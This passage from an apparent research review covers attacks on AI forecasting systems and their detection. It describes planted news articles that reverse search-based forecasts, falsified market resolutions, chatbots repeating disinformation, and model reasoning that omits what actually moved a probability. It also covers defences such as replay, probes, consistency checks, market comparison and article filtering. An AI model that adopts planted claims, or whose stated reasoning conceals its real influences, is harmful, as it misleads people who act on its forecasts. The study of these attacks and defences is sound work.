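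### When the outcome itself is false

All the scores in earlier sections depend on outcomes being recorded correctly. If a false input changes a forecast, the outcome can later expose the error, but if someone falsifies the outcome, the score itself is corrupted and an honest forecaster looks wrong.

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.05 to an event that does not happen. The forecast's Brier score is 0.0025. If someone falsifies the record to show that the event happened, the score becomes 0.9025, while an attacked forecast of 0.95 would score 0.0025. Falsifying the record in this way for even 1% of a forecaster's questions, all with forecasts of 0.05, worsens the average score by 0.009. Shifting every forecast by 0.095 would worsen the expected score by the same amount.

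Many markets settle on one named source, which gives people a financial reason to tamper with it. In November 2025, a Polymarket bet on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad depended on a map published by the Institute for the Study of War, a research organisation in Washington. Around the deadline, the map briefly showed a Russian advance. The institute later said that someone had made an unauthorised edit, which it removed before the next day's work began. It did not say that the editor had placed a bet, so the motive is unconfirmed.

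Manipulators can also target measurements. In April 2026, the French weather service, Météo-France, filed a complaint about suspected tampering with a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris. Sudden jumps in the readings had coincided with winning bets on Polymarket about the day's highest temperature. If a forecaster reads the same station that settles the question, heating the sensor could falsify both the forecaster's input and the recorded outcome.

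Sometimes the weak point is the procedure for settling disputes. In March 2025, a Polymarket question on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States, with about $7 million in bets, settled as "yes" although the two countries had not signed one. Holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on disputed outcomes, and reports at the time attributed about a quarter of the votes to one holder. Whether this was an attack or a bad decision, a forecaster that had correctly given the deal a low probability would have received a very poor score.

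No scoring rule can detect errors in the recorded outcome, because all of them take that outcome as given. An evaluator has to check it against a second source, preferably one that no bets depend on.

### Planted stories and honest mistakes in AI search

Chatbots that search the web already repeat disinformation. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers.

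How often chatbots repeat disinformation depends heavily on the questions. In the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues (2025) found that only 5% of answers from four chatbots repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites. They concluded that the chatbots mostly cited the Pravda network when reliable sources had little on the subject. This agrees with Zhang and Stadie's finding that extensive genuine coverage pushed planted articles down the search results.

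A single web page can be enough to change an AI's answer when there is no competing coverage. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating it as fact, although Anthropic's Claude did not. The success rate could be far lower on a contested political question, because this subject was trivial and nobody had written about it before. But the test used the live web, which Lu and Zhang, and Zhang and Stadie, had avoided.

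None of these tests required the AI system to give a probability. They show that planted text can reach an AI system through an ordinary search, but they don't measure how far that text would move a forecast.

AI search tools also make many mistakes without an attacker's involvement. In 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight of these tools extracts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. More than 60% of the answers to its 1,600 queries were wrong. A forecaster that attributes a real article to the wrong date or outlet may shift its probability as much as one that reads a fabricated article. An unexplained shift is therefore weak evidence of an attacker unless someone finds the false document and shows that it was planted.

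### No confirmed attack on a deployed forecaster

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports that founders of AI forecasting startups say their systems trade stocks and bet on the prediction market Kalshi, so an attacker could profit from moving their forecasts. The closest thing to an attack on a deployed system is a test described by Zeng and colleagues, in which researchers gave five false web pages directly to the products.

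The tournament results are evidence against a crude attack on all the bots' forecasts. Shifting every near-even forecast by 0.3 would have lowered the bot team's score by about 22 points per question, yet in 2026 the bots almost tied with the professionals. Such an attack could have gone unnoticed only if the bots would otherwise have been far better than the professionals.

The lack of a confirmed case means much less for subtler manipulation. A trading firm that lost money to a fabricated article would have little reason to announce it, and may never have traced the loss to the article. A tournament might not expose an attack on one valuable question either. Suppose planted news had misled six of the ten bots, the minimum needed to move the bot team's median forecast from 0.1 to 0.9, on one of the 99 spring questions, and the event had not happened. The team would have lost 220 points on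 that question but only 2.2 points on its average, little more than one standard error.

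## Checks that do not wait for the outcome

Someone who has to act before a question resolves can still check the forecast by rerunning it without some of its sources, asking related questions, tracking the probability over time, comparing it with a market price, or screening the source articles. Rerunning is the most direct way to find out which article moved the forecast, but someone still has to check whether that article is true.

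### Running the forecast again without one source

To replay a forecast, the operator removes one article from the model's input, runs the model again and compares the two probabilities. If a single planted article shifted the forecast, removing it should roughly restore the clean forecast.

Sarfati and colleagues ran each of 354 questions with all its articles, then again with each article removed in turn, which gave 1,303 comparisons. They averaged three runs of each version to reduce ordinary variation. They also compared the wording of the reasoning before and after each removal, using the differences among the three runs with all articles as a noise floor.

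The reasoning did not reflect 23% of the removals that moved the probability by more than 0.05 (107 of 460). Across all the comparisons, the correlation between the change in the probability and the change in the text was only 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Inserted false articles left a clearer trace in the model's reasoning. The model adopted the false article and cited it openly on 81.2% of questions, mentioned but rejected it on 14.7%, and adopted it silently on only 2.5%. Zhang and Stadie found similar results with stronger models. The invented event was the stated reason for 95% of the attacked single-search forecasts, and only 6% of the rationales questioned whether it had happened. The reasoning therefore shows fairly well which article mattered when that article reports a dramatic invented event. Subtly altered articles may leave less trace, but neither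 study measured this.

The model's written reasoning may not show an influence, partly because the model has often reached its forecast before it starts to reason. When Sarfati and colleagues made a related 32-billion-parameter model answer immediately, it gave its usual answer on 67% of questions, with almost the same confidence. Immediate answers also cost 50 to 70 times less, so an operator could use them for a first round of replays, although the study did not test that.

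Replay results are noisy too. If the variation between clean runs of Lu and Zhang's standard forecaster (0.06 on average) follows a bell curve, an operator needs about 18 runs with an article and 18 without it for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.05. Testing five articles takes 108 runs. That is a lot of computing for one forecast, but a comparison of Brier scores needed 3,140 settled questions to detect a shift of the same size. For a shift of 0.2, two runs of each version are enough.

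Removing one article at a time works poorly when several contain the same false story. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, a single planted article had more than half the effect of five, so removing one of the five would change little. The operator would have to group articles about the same event and remove each group together.

Replay also measures an article's influence on the forecast, but true articles influence forecasts too, as Zhang and Stadie's control with genuine articles showed. An operator who finds the decisive article still has to check whether it is true.

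### Reading the model's internal activations

A language model computes numbers called activations as it processes text. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads these activations, to estimate whether a forecast would turn out right. They then compared the probe's estimates before and after removing or inserting an article.

The change in the probe's estimate correlated at 0.57 with the change in the stated probability, against 0.22 for the change in the text. The two correlations are not strictly comparable, because the first covers both removals and insertions and the second only removals. The probe got the direction of the change right in 84% of cases, and in 78.5% of the 107 cases where the reasoning had not changed.

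The probe, which Sarfati and colleagues call a "lie detector", detects influences that the model's reasoning leaves out, rather than falsehoods in the news. It is less useful against planted articles than the correlation suggests, because an operator needs a second run without the article to see the probe's estimate change, and anyone who has that run can compare the two probabilities directly. The probe could still help confirm that a small change is real, but it requires access to the model's activations, which customers of a commercial chatbot do not have.

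### Related questions must add up

Probabilities for related events have to obey the laws of probability. If a forecaster gives 0.6 to a Democratic win and 0.6 to a Republican win in the same election, anyone can tell before the election that at least one forecast must be wrong.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned ten such laws into tests. The simplest is negation, which requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 1. They measure a violation by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. In their imaginary market, the forecasts are the opening prices, and a trader who changes a price earns the resulting improvement in the log score. For forecasts p and q of an event and its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

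V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The inconsistency score is zero when p + q = 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing the test.

Suppose an operator had also asked the Tether forecaster whether the company would stay solvent through 2025. The forecasts for this second question are invented.

| | Insolvent? | Solvent? | Sum | Guaranteed profit |
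|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Attack moves one forecast | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.80 | 1.08 |
| Attack moves both forecasts | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0 |

The profit is more than a hundred times the threshold when the attack moves only one forecast, but the forecasts pass the check perfectly when it moves both. A model that treats a false story about Tether filing for bankruptcy as true should adjust both forecasts to match, so the more fully it relies on the story, the more consistent its forecasts will be.

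The check therefore works best when the search finds the planted article for one question and misses it for the other. Zhang and Stadie's best single-search design found the article in 17% of stock runs. If the two searches were independent, only one question would be affected in 91% of the cases where at least one was. For a system that finds the article 90% of the time, that share falls to 18%, so the check is least likely to reveal a planted article in the systems most likely to read one. The real shares are probably lower, because searches on opposite versions of a question overlap.

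Models often fail these checks without any attack. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed more than half of its negation tests. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer forecaster that combined GPT-5.1 with a news search. Its average squared negation error was 0.047, which means the two probabilities typically missed summing to 1 by about 0.22. An alarm set at Paleka and colleagues' threshold would go off very often. Models do better when the questions concern a single event. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found most models highly consistent across an event's possible outcomes.

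A sudden rise in inconsistency does not prove an attack either. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probabilities that a stock's return would fall in various ranges, then calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee from the answers together. The average ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked against the most consistent model to 20 cents against the least consistent. Telling their main test model the company's name and a real headline significantly increased its inconsistency, and irrelevant details could increase it tenfold. Training can also increase some kinds of inconsistency. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training an 8-billion-parameter model to forecast reduced most kinds of violation but increased negation violations by 46%.

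Developers may also remove the evidence by repairing inconsistent forecasts. Yuan and colleagues trained a second model to read the forecasts and reasoning for a group of related questions and reconcile them. This reduced violations by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. A simpler repair moves the forecasts to the nearest consistent values, which changes the attacked pair of 0.95 and 0.85 to 0.55 and 0.45. These sum to 1, but the forecast of insolvency is still 0.40 above the clean one. Operators who want to use consistency to detect manipulation should therefore test the forecasts before any repair.

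Across models, more consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues found a correlation of up to 0.92 between one test of conditional probabilities and the Brier score. This result helps in choosing between forecasters, but not in judging a single forecast. They point out that a forecaster that always answers 0.5 passes several of the consistency tests.

### Probabilities that move too much

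Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, show how to test the series of probabilities a forecaster gives as news arrives. They measure movement as the sum of squared changes in the probability, and uncertainty as π(1 − π), where π is the current probability. For a rational forecaster, average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty.

To see why, take one update from π to π′. Movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

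(π′ − π)² − [π(1 − π) − π′(1 − π′)] = (2π − 1)(π − π′).

A rational forecaster cannot predict the direction of its own next update, because if it could, it would already have changed its forecast. The average of π − π′ is therefore zero from any starting point, and so is the average of the whole expression.

An attack can push this difference either way.

| Before | After | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Difference |
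|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.640 | 0.080 | +0.56 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.063 | 0.163 | −0.10 |

The test shows the Tether shift as excess movement and the false confidence in the last row as too little movement. It cannot detect any shift that starts at 0.5, and attacks of different kinds can cancel out in the average.

A single question is rarely enough to show that a forecaster is irrational. Suppose a false story moves a forecast from 0.15 to 0.95 and a denial brings it back to 0.15. The total movement, measured as the sum of the squared changes, is 1.28. Augenblick and Rabin's limit for a question that starts at 0.15 is 1.95, which a rational forecaster exceeds at most 5% of the time, so the test does not reject this swing. The limit is that high because it has to hold for every possible pattern of news. An evaluator who had decided in advance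 to look for this swing could use a much stricter test. A rational forecaster at 0.15 reaches 0.95 at most 16% of the time, and falls back to 0.15 from there at most 6% of the time, so both happen less than 1% of the time. However, this test requires the forecast to swing back, which depends on someone exposing the story.

With many questions, the evaluator can test whether the average difference is zero. Augenblick and Rabin advise doing this only if the total movement is at least 3. A question that starts at 0.15 and runs until it settles contributes 0.1275 on average, so the evaluator would need about 24 such questions.

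Random variation in a language model's answers also counts as movement. Variation as large as that in Lu and Zhang's forecaster would add about 0.006 per update, or 0.34 over 60 daily updates, more than the 0.25 that a rational forecaster starting at 0.5 would show on average over the whole question. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applied the test to language-model agents, warns about the same bias. Averaging several runs at each update reduces this bias.

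Honest forecasters do not always pass. Augenblick and Rabin found that forecasts of geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people moved 20% too much, while prices on the betting exchange Betfair showed almost no excess movement. Language models can err the other way. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) compared models' confidence at the start and end of their reasoning, and found that they tended to become more convinced of whatever they had first leaned towards. An operator would need to know a forecaster's usual pattern before treating a deviation as suspicious.

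Records of this kind could also help with replay. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecaster that updates a probability and a summary of the evidence after each search step. If the probability jumps after one search, the operator knows to remove that search's articles first.

### Comparison with a market or a crowd

Many questions have a market price that anyone can compare with the forecast immediately. Lu and Zhang propose monitoring calibration against market or crowd forecasts, and their most extreme cases show why this is appealing.

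| Question | Market | Clean forecast | Attacked forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Tether be insolvent in 2025? | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Will China unban Bitcoin by June 30? | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Will Nice win the French football league? | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Will Denis Villeneuve's next film be related to *Dune*? | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

On all four questions, the clean forecast is within 0.25 of the market price and the attacked forecast is at least 0.68 away from it. Attacks are harder to detect this way on typical questions. The standard forecaster's clean forecasts averaged 0.49, although only 15% of the events happened. If market prices averaged close to 15%, clean forecasts were usually about 0.34 from the market price, and the attack towards "yes" added 0.215. An alarm that caught most attacks would also flag many clean forecasts.

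The check would work better with a better forecaster. Suppose clean forecasts match market prices on average, and the gap between forecast and price has a standard deviation of 0.2. If an attacker raises every forecast by 0.05, an evaluator needs about 126 questions to detect the shift, compared with 785 for the bias test, which has to wait for outcomes. The check needs fewer questions because prices vary less than outcomes, which are always 0 or 1.

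A targeted attack is still hard to see in the average. If an attacker raises 20 of 1,000 forecasts by 0.4, the average rises by 0.008, or 1.3 standard errors. Checking individual gaps is more useful. Flagging every gap of at least 0.4 would catch about 10 of the 20 attacked forecasts, along with about 45 of the 980 honest ones. A flag isn't enough evidence to call a forecast manipulated, but someone could check the sources of all 55.

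Comparing a forecast with a market price fails if the attacker has also manipulated the price, which people have done before, or if traders believed the same false report. It also fails if the forecaster copies the price. Averaging its own estimate with the price halves the gap between forecast and market, so an attack has to shift that estimate twice as far to trigger the same alarm.

Treating every disagreement as an error would also discard what an AI forecaster adds. Alur and colleagues looked for the best weighted average of AIA Forecaster's probabilities and market prices. On their harder set of market questions, that average gave the AI about a third of the weight, even though the market was more accurate than the AI. On ForecastBench's market questions, the AI got 87% of the weight.

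Other AI forecasters can stand in for a market, but they are not fully independent of one another. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten language-model agents provided about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters, and that adding more agents did not help. It attributes this lack of independence to the training that aligns models with human preferences.

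### Screening the articles

An operator can also ask a model whether the articles are genuine. Zhang and Stadie showed four models 975 passages, one in five of which was fabricated. They presented the passages one at a time and asked whether each was fabricated.

| Model | Fabricated passages flagged | Genuine passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% |
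| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% |
| All four | 98% | 46% |

About 65% of the flagged passages were therefore genuine. In an archive where only one passage in 1,000 was fabricated, about one flag in 470 would be correct. The models have no record of events after their training ended, so real and invented news both look unfamiliar.

They can still tell which passage looks most suspicious. When Zhang and Stadie told them that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, they chose the right one 94% of the time. They have difficulty telling whether any passage is fabricated in the first place.

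Zhang and Stadie also tested two defences that act on the articles. In filtering, the model checks each passage before forecasting and discards those it classifies as fabricated. This cut the reversal rate from 74% to 23%, close to the 20% seen when the search did not find the planted article. The filter removed almost every fabricated passage, but also 34% of the genuine ones and 47% of the genuine articles that the researchers had added as fresh news. Only 37% of the clean forecasts that had been large enough to act on were still large enough after filtering and kept the same direction.

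The other defence splits the archive into eight parts, makes a separate forecast from each, and reports the median, so a single planted article can affect only one of the eight forecasts. The reversal rate was 82% when all eight forecasts were shown the article and 14% when only one was. That comparison favours the defence, because an undefended system would not always find the article. When the systems did their own searching on ForecastBench questions, splitting the archive cut the rate from 22%, for an ordinary single search, to 14%. It also reduced the response to a genuine new article by about a third, because the median discounts a lone report whether it is true or false.

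The table shows how many decisions changed when there was no attack. Some would have changed anyway between two runs of the undefended system.

| Defence | Clean decisions changed | Changed by an ordinary rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 27% | 18% |
| Splitting the archive | 21% | 9% |
| Both together | 29% | 9% |

With both defences, one planted article reversed 11% of opposing forecasts, about as many as an ordinary rerun did. But the system discarded 39% of the genuine passages it read and made 48 model calls per forecast instead of one. The share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62% to 76%. Splitting also requires control of the archive, so systems that search the open web cannot use it.

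Lu and Zhang tested similar defences on smaller models. Making a separate forecast from each article and taking the median cut the average shift caused by one planted article from 0.13 to 0.03, and the shift caused by five from 0.215 to 0.132. Restricting the search to the 2,000 most common publishers eliminated the effect of articles from obscure sites without reducing accuracy on clean questions. They recommend basing such lists on verified domains or signed news feeds. A list that included official filings and press-release wires would still have admitted the false Avon and Walmart announcements.

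Machine-written text is often unusually predictable. A filter based on this removed all of Lu and Zhang's standard planted articles, but also discarded 5% of genuine news. Stronger models may write text that is harder to detect. A different detector, which Zhang and Stadie used only for measurement, rated 226 of their 230 drafted articles on market questions as similar to genuine news.

In both studies, attackers who adapted to a defence made it less effective, and this was also true of filtering and splitting combined.

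### Whether to monitor forecasts or articles

Zhang and Stadie conclude that detection has to examine the passages a system retrieves, and that monitoring its forecasts does not help. Lu and Zhang would also check sources, but they would monitor calibration against market prices too.

Zhang and Stadie found that average accuracy barely changed under attack. This is a good reason not to rely on accuracy, but they did not test a comparison with market prices, which would have exposed the Tether forecast before the question settled. Lu and Zhang did not test their proposal either, and an average gap from the market can miss a few attacked questions, just as an average score can.

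The evidence supports using forecasts to choose which questions to investigate, then checking the articles behind those forecasts for manipulation. If each forecast in the earlier example of 1,000 questions, 20 of them with attacked forecasts, draws on five passages, a model that judged every passage as accurately as Zhang and Stadie's did would wrongly flag about 2,300 genuine ones. The market alarm would flag 55 forecasts. Replay could then identify the decisive article behind each, and 55 articles are few enough for a person to check against an official record or a second independent source. This would still miss half of the attacked forecasts, and more if the shifts were smaller. Neither study tested this sequence.

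In 29% of attacked runs, AIA Forecaster's supervisor agent noted that only one report supported the event or that other coverage didn't mention it. Nothing in the system's design uses this warning, and the supervisor seldom overrode the other agents' average. Zhang and Stadie suggest a rule that gives less weight to events with a single source. The rule would need no extra model calls, but it would make the system slower to respond to a true story that only one outlet had reported so far.
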